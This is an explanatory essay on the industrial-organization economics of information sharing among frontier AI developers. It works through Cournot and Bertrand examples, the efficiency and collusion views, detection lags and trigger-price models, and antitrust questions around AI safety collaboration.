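# The oligopoly economics of information sharing among frontier AI developers

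## Competition among few firms, and why information matters to it

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's best choice depends on what the others do, such as the two petrol stations in a small town. Economists in industrial organization, the field that studies how firms compete, have been studying since the 1980s what happens in such markets when sellers learn more about each other. Information sharing is any flow of one firm's private information to its rivals, whether through a private phone call, a trade association report or a public announcement. It can help each firm plan better, but it can also help all of them stop competing.

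Frontier AI developers, the firms that train models at or near the highest capability level of the day, also form an oligopoly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from a research group that follows the industry, shows that only a handful of companies build these systems and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's firm, now SpaceXAI) as the five with the most resources. In August 2026, a portfolio manager cited in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* did not think that Meta or Musk's firm had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. The group is small, but other firms can still join it. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that does economic research for governments, counts eight developers offering the best quality for the price, compared with two developers three years earlier.

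People outside these firms, and some inside them, want the firms to tell each other and the public more about their safety practices and what their models can do. We need a few ideas from oligopoly theory to judge that request.

### Choosing quantities and choosing prices

A firm's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given what its rivals choose. If the café next door opens at seven, opening at half past six may be a best response. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. Driving on the right is an equilibrium in France, since a driver who switches sides alone risks a crash.

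In quantity competition, or Cournot competition, firms choose how much to supply and the market sets the price. Think of two fishing boats that land their catch at the same harbour each morning. Suppose the price of a crate in dollars is 100 minus the total number of crates, and that each crate costs $10 to catch. If the boats land q₁ and q₂ crates, boat 1 earns (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, which is highest at

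q₁ = (90 − q₂) / 2.

The same formula holds for boat 2 with the labels swapped. Both formulas hold at once only when each boat lands 30 crates. The price is then $40, and each boat makes a profit of $900.

If boat 2 now expands to 40 crates, the formula shows that boat 1's best response falls to 25. The extra fish lower the price, so each further crate earns boat 1 less than before, and stopping sooner is more profitable.

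In price competition, or Bertrand competition, firms set prices and buyers choose which firm to buy from. If two firms sell exactly the same thing at the same unit cost, each can take the whole market by undercutting the other by a cent, so the price falls to cost. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, uses this as its base case. Most rivals sell things that differ a little, though, if only in location, and then the price settles above cost.

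Take the two petrol stations. A fill-up costs a station $30, and the number of fill-ups it sells in a day is 90, minus twice its own price, plus the other station's price. Its best response is

p₁ = (150 + p₂) / 4,

and in equilibrium both charge $50, sell 40 fill-ups and make $800 a day. If the other station goes up to $58, the best response rises to $52. Some of the other station's customers have come over, so there are more people on whom to earn a slightly higher margin, and losing a few of them matters less.

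Firms that compete by choosing quantities tend to produce less when a rival expands, while firms that compete by choosing prices tend to raise them when a rival does. In economists' terms, quantities are usually strategic substitutes and prices are usually strategic complements. Xavier Vives explains the distinction in a chapter of the Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Information Sharing* (2006). The distinction matters here because the same information can be beneficial under one kind of competition and harmful under the other.

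Which model fits a market depends partly on the time horizon. Vives again uses the example of petrol stations in a small town. In the short run, with the stations already built, they compete on price, while over the years they compete on location and capacity. Kreps and Scheinkman's *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* connects the two models through a game in which firms first choose how much to produce, then see each other's production, then compete on price. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is the same as in Cournot's model.

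Frontier AI has features of both price and capacity competition. Developers post prices for access to their models, which looks like price competition among products that differ. But they also commit large sums to computing power. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. It would therefore be a mistake to rely on one economic model of competition to answer every question.

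The firms in the boat and petrol station examples above knew everything, including the demand formula and each other's costs, but real firms have to guess. A skipper who doesn't know the other boat's costs has to guess its catch, and will sometimes land too much or too little. Firms therefore have a reason to share information that is unrelated to avoiding competition. *Information sharing in oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri's survey of the theory, explains that the incentive comes from changing what firms know before they compete. A regulator who finds rivals exchanging data therefore can't infer a conspiracy from the exchange alone. But *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), by economists at the OECD, notes that every benefit of this kind comes from reducing uncertainty, and uncertainty about rivals is part of what keeps firms competing.

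### Meeting once and meeting again

If both petrol stations charged $60, each would make $900 a day, more than the $800 they make in equilibrium. But they can't reach this outcome in a one-shot market, where firms compete only once, like ice cream sellers at a one-day fair. If one station charges $60, the other does best by charging $52.50. It then makes $1,012.50, and the station charging $60 makes only $675. Each owner can foresee this, so neither charges $60.

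Most firms compete with each other repeatedly, so undercutting a rival now can reduce a firm's later profits. Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard, in their chapter of the Swedish Competition Authority volume, use three profit levels: N from ordinary competition, C when firms hold back together, and D for a firm that undercuts while the others hold back. D is the largest and N the smallest. For the petrol stations, N is $800, C is $900 and D is $1,012.50. Suppose both owners have been charging $60, and each expects the other to return to $50 for good after any undercutting. An owner who undercuts gains $112.50 on the first day and loses $100 on every day after that. Unless the owner cares very little about future profits, undercutting is not worthwhile, and the $60 price can last.

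The threat of retaliation only prevents cheating if there is no known last day. Neither firm would fear retaliation on the last day, so both would cheat. Since both would expect this, they would also cheat on the day before, and so on back to the first day.

Rivals that compete repeatedly will not necessarily hold back, because the same market usually has many equilibria, some with high prices and some with low ones. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economists can say little about whether a particular industry will reach a collusive equilibrium, or which one. Economists can say what would make collusion easier to sustain, which is less informative but still useful.

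Firms can reach the $60 price in two ways. In tacit coordination, they have no agreement, but each holds back from competing because it expects the others to respond. For example, one station raises its price to $60, and the other sees this and follows. In explicit collusion, firms do the same by communicating and agreeing, as when the two owners settle the price over the phone. Economists often call tacit coordination "tacit collusion", but Ivaldi and colleagues think "coordination" would be the better word for lawyers, since the firms need not have communicated.

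It is unclear how often tacit coordination succeeds. In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) discuss a case where it plausibly could, in which two petrol stations see each other's prices perfectly and can change their own at once. Neither would gain by cutting its price, because the other would respond immediately. But they consider such cases rare, and point out that Canadian authorities investigating petrol stations found sellers phoning one another to agree on prices and on the timing of increases. That the sellers took the risk of calling suggests that tacit coordination was not enough.

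Green and colleagues also distinguish starting a scheme from running it. Firms might talk once to settle the terms and then follow them without communicating again. Economists would still call that explicit collusion, while lawyers would probably call it a "tacit agreement". The label matters because explicit price-fixing is unlawful almost everywhere, while purely tacit coordination generally isn't, as the OECD (2012) observed. Information sharing is one of the practices between these extremes that make coordination easier without amounting to an agreement.

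### What coordination needs

Firms need three things to hold back from competing, whether tacitly or explicitly. The list goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1964 work, and the OECD uses it to test any exchange of information between rivals.

The sellers need a common understanding of what holding back means. The petrol stations have to settle on $60 rather than $57 or $64, and agree on whether a free coffee counts as a price cut. This may be easy for two sellers of one product, but it is much harder to do without talking when several sellers offer different products and each would like slightly different terms.

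Colluding firms need monitoring, which means being able to tell whether a rival has departed from the coordinated conduct. A gas station owner can see a rival's posted price from across the road, but not a loyalty rebate to the rival's regular customers. If the owner sells fewer fill-ups one week, a secret discount may be drawing customers away, or people may be driving less. Stigler thought secret price cuts were the central problem for any group of colluding firms.

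The firms also need a credible punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues say it must cost cheaters more than they gain by cheating, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to carry it out. A threat to give petrol away for a year fails the second requirement, because carrying it out would ruin the owner who made it. Going back to $50 meets that requirement, since competition would produce that anyway.

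Information can help with all three. Talking about future plans helps firms find common terms. Data on sales or prices lets them see who has deviated from those terms, and the sooner they notice, the less the cheater earns before the others react.

### Three kinds of information

The kind of information firms share matters at least as much as whether they share any. Distinguishing three kinds helps in judging frontier developers.

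- Facts about demand or cost. One petrol station tells the other that the council will close the bridge in June. For an AI developer this might be how fast companies are taking up coding tools, or what it pays for an hour of computing.
- Conduct information, meaning what a firm is doing or plans to do. For the station it is tomorrow's price. For a developer it is prices, compute use or release dates.
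- Safety know-how, meaning knowledge that makes a model safer for whoever uses it, such as a test method or a fix. The station's version is how to stop a pump from leaking.

The risk to competition depends on the kind of information shared. Information about firms' conduct is the most dangerous, since firms would want to align their conduct and check each other's. The OECD treats future plans as more sensitive than past data. Information about demand and cost is an intermediate case. It helps firms plan, but it also helps a firm work out whether its sales are falling because the market is weak or because a rival is undercutting it. Vives's ranking in the Swedish Competition Authority volume is similar. It puts firm-level prices and quantities, and private talk about future plans, at high risk of collusion, firm-level demand and cost data at medium risk, and industry totals at low risk.

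The OECD treats technical information, including information about safety, as generally lower risk, provided it has no connection to the things on which firms might coordinate. A station that shares a fix for a leaking pump does not reveal tomorrow's price, and the town is better off if both stations have the fix.

For frontier AI this condition is easy to break. A developer that shares the method behind a safety test has shared know-how. If it also shares the results for a model it hasn't released, it has told its rivals that the model exists, roughly how capable it is, and perhaps how soon it could go on sale. A promise to test every new model for three months before release is a safety practice, but it also sets a release schedule. A large part of what people want from these firms is information about capability levels, which can fall on either side of the line depending on its timing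 and detail.

### The question for frontier AI

Could openness about safety and capability help frontier developers coordinate, and would that be bad? They might coordinate on prices, on release pace (how fast they train and release more capable models), or on restraint, meaning a slower release pace or more safety effort than competition alone would produce.

When firms coordinate on prices, buyers pay more and get less. People disagree about whether coordinating on the pace of development also harms buyers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that subscribers sued after the heads of four developers publicly backed a slowdown in September 2026. The subscribers argued that consumers are harmed when progress is slower than it would be under competition. That argument is hard to fault for an ordinary product, but it is weaker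 if there is a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one developer's speed creates and all developers bear. Competition could then push every developer to go faster than any of them would like, and faster than is good for their customers.

Joint restraint depends on the same three conditions as a price cartel. Developers who would each slow down if the others did must agree on what slowing down means, be able to see whether the others are doing it, and have a response ready if they aren't. A disclosure that makes restraint workable may therefore make high prices workable too, unless developers can share the information restraint requires without sharing information useful for fixing prices.

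## The efficiency view: sharing helps firms that are not colluding

In the early 1980s economists began to work out when non-colluding rivals would want to share information, and whether their customers would gain. They used models in which firms compete only once. This leaves no room for tacit coordination, so sharing matters only because firms choose differently when they know more. According to the efficiency view, which grew out of this work, rivals often exchange information just to plan better, and banning the exchange may leave everyone worse off.

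### Promising before knowing

Almost all of these models follow the same sequence. Each firm decides whether to share its information before receiving it. It then receives a private signal, such as a demand forecast that may be wrong, and if it promised to share, its rivals receive the signal too. Each firm then chooses its output or price, and they compete only once. In *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing* (Li, 1985), an outside agency passes on the reports, much as a trade association might, and firms can promise to share all, part or none of their information.

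The order matters because a firm that decides whether to share information before it has learned anything can't reveal anything through that decision. If a firm already knows that demand is weak when it offers to share, its rivals may learn something from the offer itself.

Novshek and Sonnenschein wrote one of the earliest of these models in 1982. In it, two firms choose quantities without knowing how strong demand is, and they concluded that the firms wouldn't care whether they pooled all their information or none of it. Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, traced this result to the model's assumption that each firm believes its rival's data match its own. That belief makes sense only if everyone's data are perfectly accurate, in which case there is nothing to share. Clarke worked out what each firm should believe about the other's data and found that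 the firms in an industry never all want to pool. Gal-Or's *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1985) and Li's paper both confirmed that sharing nothing is the only equilibrium, and Li's proof covers any number of firms.

### Two boats and one forecast

An example with two fishing boats shows why. Suppose catching fish costs nothing, and the price of a crate in dollars is *a* minus the total number of crates, where *a* measures the strength of demand. Each day, *a* is either 18 (a good day) or 6 (a bad day), with equal probability. Boat 1's skipper has a friend at the market who phones each morning with the value of *a*, while Boat 2's skipper knows only the odds.

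Start with the case where boat 1 keeps the forecast to itself. It earns (a − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, which is highest at

q₁ = (a − q₂) / 2.

Boat 2 has to choose the same catch for both kinds of day. The average value of *a* is 12, so its best response is

q₂ = (12 − average q₁) / 2.

Averaging boat 1's formula over the two kinds of day gives average q₁ = (12 − q₂) / 2. Both equations hold only if q₂ and the average of q₁ each equal 4. So boat 2 lands 4 crates every day, while boat 1 lands (18 − 4) / 2 = 7 crates on a good day and (6 − 4) / 2 = 1 crate on a bad day.

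On a good day the harbour gets 11 crates and the price is $7, so boat 1 earns $49 and boat 2 earns $28. On a bad day it gets 5 crates at $1 each, and the boats earn $1 and $4. Boat 1's expected profit is (49 + 1) / 2 = $25, and boat 2's is (28 + 4) / 2 = $16.

Buyers gain too, since many would have paid more than the going price. Economists call the total of these savings consumer surplus. Here it equals half the square of the number of crates, which is $60.50 on a good day and $12.50 on a bad one, or $36.50 on average.

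Now suppose boat 1 shares the forecast. Both skippers know *a*, and each lands a third of it, which is 6 crates on a good day and 2 on a bad one. The price is $6 or $2, and each boat earns $36 or $4, an average of $20. Consumer surplus is $72 or $8, an average of $40.

In the last row of the table, the boats share the forecast and then act as a single seller. Together they land half of *a*, which is 9 crates when *a* is 18 and 3 crates when *a* is 6.

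| | Boat 1 | Boat 2 | Both boats | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $25 | $16 | $41 | $36.50 | $77.50 |
| Sharing, then competing | $20 | $20 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Sharing, then colluding | depends on the split | depends on the split | $45 | $22.50 | $67.50 |

Boat 1 loses $5 a day on average by sharing. On good days, a rival that doesn't know demand is strong lands only 4 crates, which leaves room for boat 1 to land 7. A rival that does know lands 6, which costs boat 1 $13. On bad days, an informed rival cuts back to 2 crates, but fish is so cheap then that this is worth only $3 to boat 1. A skipper who has to commit in advance will therefore refuse to share. Boat 2 can't pay enough to change that, because it gains only $4 from the forecast. Buyers have no say in the decision, though sharing would make them better off by bringing in more fish on the days when they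 most want it.

Clarke found the same pattern when both firms have their own forecasts. A firm gains from pooling them only if it knows much less than its rival, in which case the rival refuses.

Clarke therefore concluded that if the firms in such a market all pool their forecasts, they must expect some other gain, most likely the $45 in the last row. This goes against the efficiency view. Clarke saw a dilemma for society, because pooled information gives the best total if the firms keep competing but also makes it easier for them to collude.

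### Demand or cost, quantity or price

Clarke's conclusion depends on firms choosing quantities. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, let two firms with competing products choose prices instead and found the opposite, that each firm wants to share what it knows about demand, whatever the other does. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, replaced the unknown demand with unknown costs that differ from firm to firm and found that both results reverse, so firms share when they choose quantities and withhold when they choose prices.

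The table gives results for the simplest setting, in which two firms sell competing products, demand is linear, and the cost per unit is constant. "Cost" means each firm's own cost, which is independent of the other's.

| Information about | Firms choose | Do firms want to share? | Consumers | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Quantities | No | Gain | Rises |
| Demand | Prices | Yes | Lose | Usually falls |
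| Own cost | Quantities | Yes | Lose | Rises |
| Own cost | Prices | No | Lose slightly | Falls |

The boat example is the case in the top row. Two petrol stations with no costs illustrate demand information under price competition. The number of fill-ups each sells is *a* minus twice its own price plus the other station's price, and again only station 1 knows whether *a* is 18 (a good day) or 6 (a bad day). If station 1 does not share this information, station 2 charges $4 every day, while station 1 charges $5.50 on good days and $2.50 on bad days. If it does, both charge $6 on good days and $2 on bad days. Sharing raises station 1's expected profit from $36.50 to $40 and station 2's from $32 to $40.

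Station 1 gains because a rival that knows demand is strong raises its price, which sends customers to Station 1. Buyers lose because the stations now charge most on the days when people most want petrol. Consumer surplus falls by $13.25, from $93.25 to $80, which is more than the stations gain. Vives, in his chapter for the Swedish Competition Authority, compares this to a monopolist, who can also get more money from customers by knowing what they will pay. The table includes "usually" because Vives's 1984 paper found that sharing can be best for society when the products are close substitutes.

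Costs work differently, because a boat that reveals its own cost doesn't tell its rival anything about the market. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total number of crates, boat 2's cost is $3 a crate, and boat 1's cost is equally likely to be $0 or $6. If boat 2 doesn't know which, it lands 3 crates every day, and boat 1 lands 4.5 when its cost is low and 1.5 when it is high. If boat 2 knows, it lands 2 crates when boat 1's cost is low and 4 when it is high, while boat 1 lands 5 or 1. Boat 1 gains because boat 2 lands less when boat 1 has the most to sell. Boat 1's expected profit rises from $11.25 to $13, and boat 2's from $9 to $10.

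Total welfare rises as well, from about $39.40 to $41.50, because more of the fish comes from whichever boat can catch it more cheaply. But buyers lose a little, because the total catch varies less and they gain more from a glut than they lose from a shortage of the same size.

Petrol stations would rather hide their costs. If station 1 reveals a high cost, station 2 expects it to charge more and raises its own price, so station 1 gains customers. But station 1 earns very little on each fill-up when its cost is high, so those customers are worth little. If it reveals a low cost, station 2 cuts its price and takes customers away when each one is valuable. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) describe Gal-Or's result as firms concealing their costs so that their prices move together less. The losses from sharing are small. With the demand formula above, *a* fixed at 12 and the same costs as the boats,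 sharing lowers station 1's expected profit from $22.50 to $21.92 and consumer surplus from $38.25 to $38.08.

By the 1990s the literature looked like a list of special cases. Raith (1996) put nearly all of them into one model and showed that a few simple principles explain them. Currarini and Feri describe two ways a firm's disclosure can affect what its rivals know. Rivals may learn more about their own prospects, which helps the firm if they adjust prices and hurts it if they adjust quantities. They may also learn more about the firm's prospects, which helps the firm in every version Raith's principle covers. Vives points out that the petrol stations with private costs are an exception.

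The distinction between demand and cost is therefore really one between conditions common to all firms and those specific to each. The price of renting chips is a cost, but it affects every AI developer that rents them, so it works just like demand in a quantity model. A developer's cost of answering a query with its own model is closer to the private costs in the table.

### What an exchange proves

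In two of the table's four rows, a firm that intends to compete would promise to share its information even if it got nothing back. So an exchange alone doesn't prove collusion, and Vives says it isn't even presumptive evidence.

Some exchanges are still more suspicious than others. If firms choose quantities, sell nearly the same thing and have flat costs, Clarke's suspicion is reasonable, because they would lose money by pooling demand forecasts unless they planned to collude. An economist therefore needs to know which row a market belongs in before drawing a conclusion either way from seeing firms share.

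Sharing information can harm customers even when firms aren't colluding, as it does when the petrol stations share their demand forecast. Vives therefore recommends that, where collusion is not a concern, authorities generally be lenient with sharing when firms compete on quantity and tough when they compete on price.

Authorities can sometimes tell which kind of competition a market has. In Airtours, for example, the European Commission concluded that the firms competed mainly on capacity. Frontier AI is harder to classify because it has features of both kinds, and Vives's rule has opposite implications depending on which matters more.

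### How fragile are the results?

Even the boats might want to share if their costs rose more and more steeply as they produced more. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, studied firms that choose quantities and have such costs. In the model, firms get the pooled forecast only if they contribute to it. Of 64 real trade associations that Kirby surveyed, 24 ran an information exchange, and 8 of those had the same rule, giving the results only to participants.

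Kirby found that if costs rise steeply enough, all the firms earn more by sharing demand forecasts, none wants to drop out, and consumers always gain. When overproducing is expensive, a good forecast saves a lot of money. The threshold isn't extreme, since with two firms and a price that falls by $1 per unit, a cost of q²/2 for producing *q* units is enough, however accurate the forecasts are. A developer that has nearly used up its computing power might well have costs like this, because serving more customers would mean renting capacity at short notice. In that case, pooling forecasts could benefit developers and their customers without any collusion.

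Differences between products have a similar effect. In Raith's framework, firms that choose quantities profit from pooling demand information if their products are different enough. The relevant measure is how much a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's price, divided by how much the firm's own extra unit lowers it. This ratio is 1 for identical products. Pooling is profitable if the ratio is below 2/(n + 1), where *n* is the number of firms, so the cut-off is 2/3 for two firms and 1/3 for five. Nobody outside the AI companies is likely to know the ratio for frontier models well enough to say whether it is below the cut-off, and it probably differs between products such as coding tools and chatbots.

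The benefit of sharing also depends on who takes part. Currarini and Feri show that two firms can gain by sharing only with each other, even if their products are identical and they choose quantities. This requires the errors in different firms' forecasts to be related. Each partner then learns more about what the firms outside the pair believe and will do, while those firms learn nothing new. The gain grows with the number of firms outside the pair. A private arrangement between two AI developers would therefore not prove collusion either.

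Some of the effects may be too small to matter. Li shows that the difference between sharing and not sharing demand information shrinks towards zero as the industry's total information grows, either because there are many firms or because each firm's forecast is good. Other effects are large. Vives argues that when firms choose quantities and exchange cost information, the savings from moving production to lower-cost firms can be much greater than the harm from market power. But he makes an exception for very concentrated markets, and frontier AI may well be one.

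### Telling the truth

Most of these models assume that firms report honestly, and the boat example shows how much their results depend on this. On a good day, boat 1's skipper would want boat 2's skipper to think that demand is weak. If boat 2 then landed only 2 crates, boat 1 would land 8 and sell them at $8 each. It would make $64, compared with $36 if its skipper told the truth and $49 if he had never offered to share. Boat 2's skipper can work this out too, and will ignore anything boat 1's skipper says about demand. Vives notes that, for this reason, firms typically can't share information that nobody can check.

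Things change if boat 1 can prove what it knows, for instance by showing the message from the market, and can decide each morning whether to do so. On a bad day it will show the message, because it then makes $4 instead of $1. Boat 2 will therefore treat silence as a sign of a good day and land 6 crates, so boat 1 reveals even the news it wanted to hide. Economists call this unravelling. It can break down if boat 1 might plausibly not have received a message, because silence is then ambiguous and the skipper can choose which news to share.

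Kirby gives two defences of the honesty assumption. Firms may be able to check each other's reports at some cost, an idea Kirby takes from Carl Shapiro's 1986 work on sharing cost information. And a trade association usually publishes only totals or averages, which a single firm can't distort much. The second defence is weak for frontier AI, where one developer out of five or so could move an average a long way. Checking is more promising, because a developer will find it harder to exaggerate or play down what an unreleased model can do if a rival or an outside auditor has tested it.

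The models also leave out repeated competition, in which the same reports could help firms police an agreed price.

### The case for freer safety collaboration

People who want AI developers to share more are usually thinking of safety rather than demand forecasts, which makes their case stronger.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure could push developers to neglect safety to the point of catastrophe, and that working together is one way to avoid this. Developers could test each other's models and catch problems that the maker had missed. They could report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them without repeating them. They could also share methods for making models behave as intended, which would avoid duplicated work and raise the weakest developers' standards.

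Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that most of this would probably survive a legal challenge. But developers can't be sure, and a cautious company may drop a useful project that no regulator would have challenged. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. A company also has good commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model away from a rival, so the example doesn't show whether fear of regulators played a part.

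In February 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice asked for comments on new guidance for competitors who want to work together. They had withdrawn the old guidance in December 2024 without replacing it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* argue that the harm from unclear rules is hard to see because it consists mostly of collaborations that never happen. The center wants "safe harbors", which are kinds of conduct that the agencies would normally not challenge.

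One of these would cover technical information about cyberattacks, whatever the firms' market share. Another would cover pooled data, such as AI training data, if an independent third party runs the pool, the data are aggregated or anonymised, the pool excludes current prices, output and business plans, and other firms in the market can join on equal terms.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the same agencies for a safe harbor that covers AI safety as well as security. It relies on Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that joint research can combine know-how that no single firm has enough of. He thinks the case is especially strong in AI, where research is expensive and often fails, and society may gain far more from a success than the firms that paid for it do. He would still exclude agreements on price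 or output and any exchange of sensitive information that the project doesn't need.

The one-shot models support part of the efficiency view. They show that competitors can have reasons to share even when they are not colluding, which is a good argument for judging exchanges by their effects rather than treating them as evidence of a conspiracy. They also give a reason to favor the center's independent third party, because firms can share only information that others will believe. Vives likewise suggests letting trade associations audit their members' reports.

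But the models don't support a general presumption that sharing is good for customers. If developers compete mainly on price, a pooled demand forecast could make their customers worse off even without collusion. The center's conditions might allow such a forecast, since it is neither a price nor a developer's business plan.

The claims about safety mostly rest on know-how, which the one-shot models leave out. A safety test or a fix for a vulnerability makes the recipient better at something, whereas a boat in those models doesn't get any better at fishing by learning its rival's cost. In the earlier example, each boat catches a crate for $10 and makes $900. Suppose each also knows a trick that would cut the other's cost by $6 a crate. If only one boat shares its trick, its own profit falls to $784 because the other boat expands its catch. If both share, each makes $1,024, and the price of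 a crate falls from $40 to $36.

Felstead's points about repeated mistakes and duplicated work are of this kind, as is Abbott's point about combining know-how. They are more robust than any result in the table of signs, because buyers gain from better and cheaper products whether firms choose prices or quantities. They leave open whether developers would do less safety research if they could count on getting each other's results. Felstead's larger hope, that collaboration would make the race less intense, needs a different argument because it depends on a danger that all the developers share.

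Felstead concedes that a safety exchange could include projected release dates or pricing plans, which could help developers coordinate without any agreement. A model in which firms compete only once can't show how serious this risk is.

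## The collusion view: sharing makes departures visible

According to the collusion view, arrangements to limit competition mostly fail because members cheat in secret. Information that exposes cheating sooner therefore makes high prices easier to maintain, even if the firms started sharing it for innocent reasons.

### Secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), Stigler assumed that firms want to collude and asked why they so often can't. Colluding firms have to enforce their agreement, which mostly means detecting price cuts, because the other firms can match a cut once they know about it. If they detect cuts slowly, they have to settle for prices only a little above the competitive level, where cheating is less tempting.

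Large customers often negotiate in private. A customer with a secret discount might mention it to other sellers, hoping they will match it. If the customer loses the discount each time it does this, it learns to keep quiet. Customers also invent offers to see what price they can get. Stigler therefore thought sellers mostly have to infer price cuts from customers changing suppliers.

Discounts are harder to keep secret when a seller gives them to many customers. Suppose rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount. If a seller gives discounts to 100 customers, rivals have a 63% chance of hearing about at least one, and with 1,000 customers they are almost certain to. Stigler predicted that collusion would work better against small buyers than large ones, and better still against governments that open sealed bids in public. By the same reasoning, AI developers would find it easier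 to coordinate on their public price lists than on discounts to a big bank.

Stigler also calculated how much pooling information helps detect cheating. In one case there are ten sellers and 100 customers, and a customer stays with the same seller 90% of the time. A cheater can raise its sales by about 50% before any rival, looking only at its own lost customers, has grounds for suspicion. If the nine rivals combine their information, the limit drops to about 29%. One weakness of pooling is that the cheater may be one of the firms in the pool.

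The same reasoning applies to things other than price. Stigler thought firms could easily agree on which laws to lobby for, but would find it much harder to agree on directions of research, where the best joint policy is unclear. This is somewhat reassuring about frontier AI, where much of the competition is in research, but less so about release dates, which are easy to state and check.

### How quickly must rivals notice?

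The detection lag is the time between a departure and its discovery by rivals. We can work out how short it has to be. Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same product, and together make a profit of M a month as long as they all charge the high price. The discount factor *d* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm puts on next month's profit relative to this month's. A firm that holds back for good gets an equal share every month, which is worth

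(M/n) × (1 + d + d² + …) = (M/n) / (1 − d).

A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market for T months, until they find out. The price then falls to cost for good, and nobody earns anything. Cheating is worth

M × (1 + d + … + dᵀ⁻¹) = M × (1 − dᵀ) / (1 − d).

Holding back is at least as good as cheating if 1/n is at least 1 − dᵀ, or

dᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

A longer lag makes the left side smaller, and more firms make the right side larger, so either can break the arrangement. The size of the profit does not affect the condition.

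The table gives the longest lag at which coordination can last, in months. The discount factors are illustrative and not estimates for any industry.

| Number of firms | d = 0.9 a month | d = 0.99 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 69 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 40 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 29 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 22 |

Suppose *d* is 0.9 and firms see their rivals' sales only in quarterly figures, so cheating can go unseen for three months. Three firms could still coordinate, but four could not. If the four start exchanging monthly figures, the lag falls to about one month and they could coordinate.

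The result is very sensitive to *d*. If *d* is 0.9 a month, a dollar of profit a year from now is worth 28 cents today. Interest rates alone would not justify such a steep discount, but *d* also reflects the chance that the arrangement will soon be worthless, for instance because a new product changes the market. If *d* is 0.99, four firms could sustain collusion even if cheating took more than two years to discover. Anyone who uses the condition to reassure regulators about a particular market therefore has to defend a value of *d*.

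The condition also makes cheating look too attractive because it assumes that the cheater takes every customer. A careful cheater would take fewer, since a firm that took them all would be caught at once. If cheating adds *g* a month to a firm's profit and the price war afterwards costs it *l* a month, the condition becomes dᵀ ≥ g / (g + l).

Suppose four firms have 100 customers each, and every customer is worth $1 a month while prices are high and nothing in a price war. If one firm secretly offers a discount and wins 10 customers from each of the others, it gains $30 a month, ignoring the cost of the discount, but risks losing the $100 a month it already earned. With *d* at 0.9, the others have almost 14 months to detect the discount and start a price war before cheating becomes profitable.

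But each firm's sales also vary by chance, typically by about 20 customers a month. Losses from cheating add up faster than these fluctuations, because good and bad months partly cancel out. A firm that waits until its total losses are twice what chance would typically produce needs 16 months to detect the cheating, which is too long for the arrangement to survive. If the three victims pool their figures, and their chance fluctuations are independent, they need a little over five months, which in this example is soon enough that the arrangement can last.

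The petrol stations from earlier show why slow detection lowers prices but doesn't always end collusion. At $60, a station gains $112.50 a day by undercutting, then loses $100 a day once the other station notices. With the same monthly *d* of 0.9, collusion at that price lasts only if the other station notices within about six months. If they settle for $55, the gain is about $28 a day and the later loss is $75, so detection can take up to about twelve months.

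### When bad luck looks like cheating

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky. One who loses 400 out of 1,000 will conclude that the die is unfair. Colluding firms must also tell bad luck from cheating, but waiting for that much evidence gives a cheater plenty of time to profit.

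Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out what firms can do about this in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms choose quantities and see the market price but not each other's output. Demand also varies at random, so a low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that buyers wanted less.

The two fishing boats have a cost of $10 a crate and make $900 a day each when they compete. The price now varies by chance around the earlier formula. If both hold back and land 22.5 crates each, the price averages $55 and each makes $1,012.50. A boat that cheats does best by landing 33.75 crates, which lowers the average price to $43.75 and earns it about $1,139. But a fall in demand can lower the price by just as much.

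Green and Porter's firms deal with this by setting a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed time before trying again to hold back. Suppose the boats set the trigger at $45, and the price falls below it on 10% of days if both hold back and 60% if one cheats. For simplicity, suppose that a skipper can cheat only by selling 33.75 crates, and that both skippers care about future days as much as today.

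A skipper who cheats for a day gains about $127 but raises the chance of a price war by 50 percentage points. A two-day war is too short to deter cheating, but a three-day war is long enough. Wars then take up 23% of days, and each boat averages about $987.

In this equilibrium nobody ever cheats, and both skippers know it. They still have to fight whenever the price drops, because cheating would become profitable if they let the drops pass. The occasional price collapses therefore sustain the collusion, though an outsider might take them as signs that the market is competitive or that a cartel has broken up.

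Now suppose the skippers show each other their catches every evening. They no longer need price wars, since they can see directly whether anyone cheated. Each boat makes the full $1,012.50. Consumer surplus falls from an average of about $1,194 a day to $1,012.50, because buyers no longer get the low prices of the price wars.

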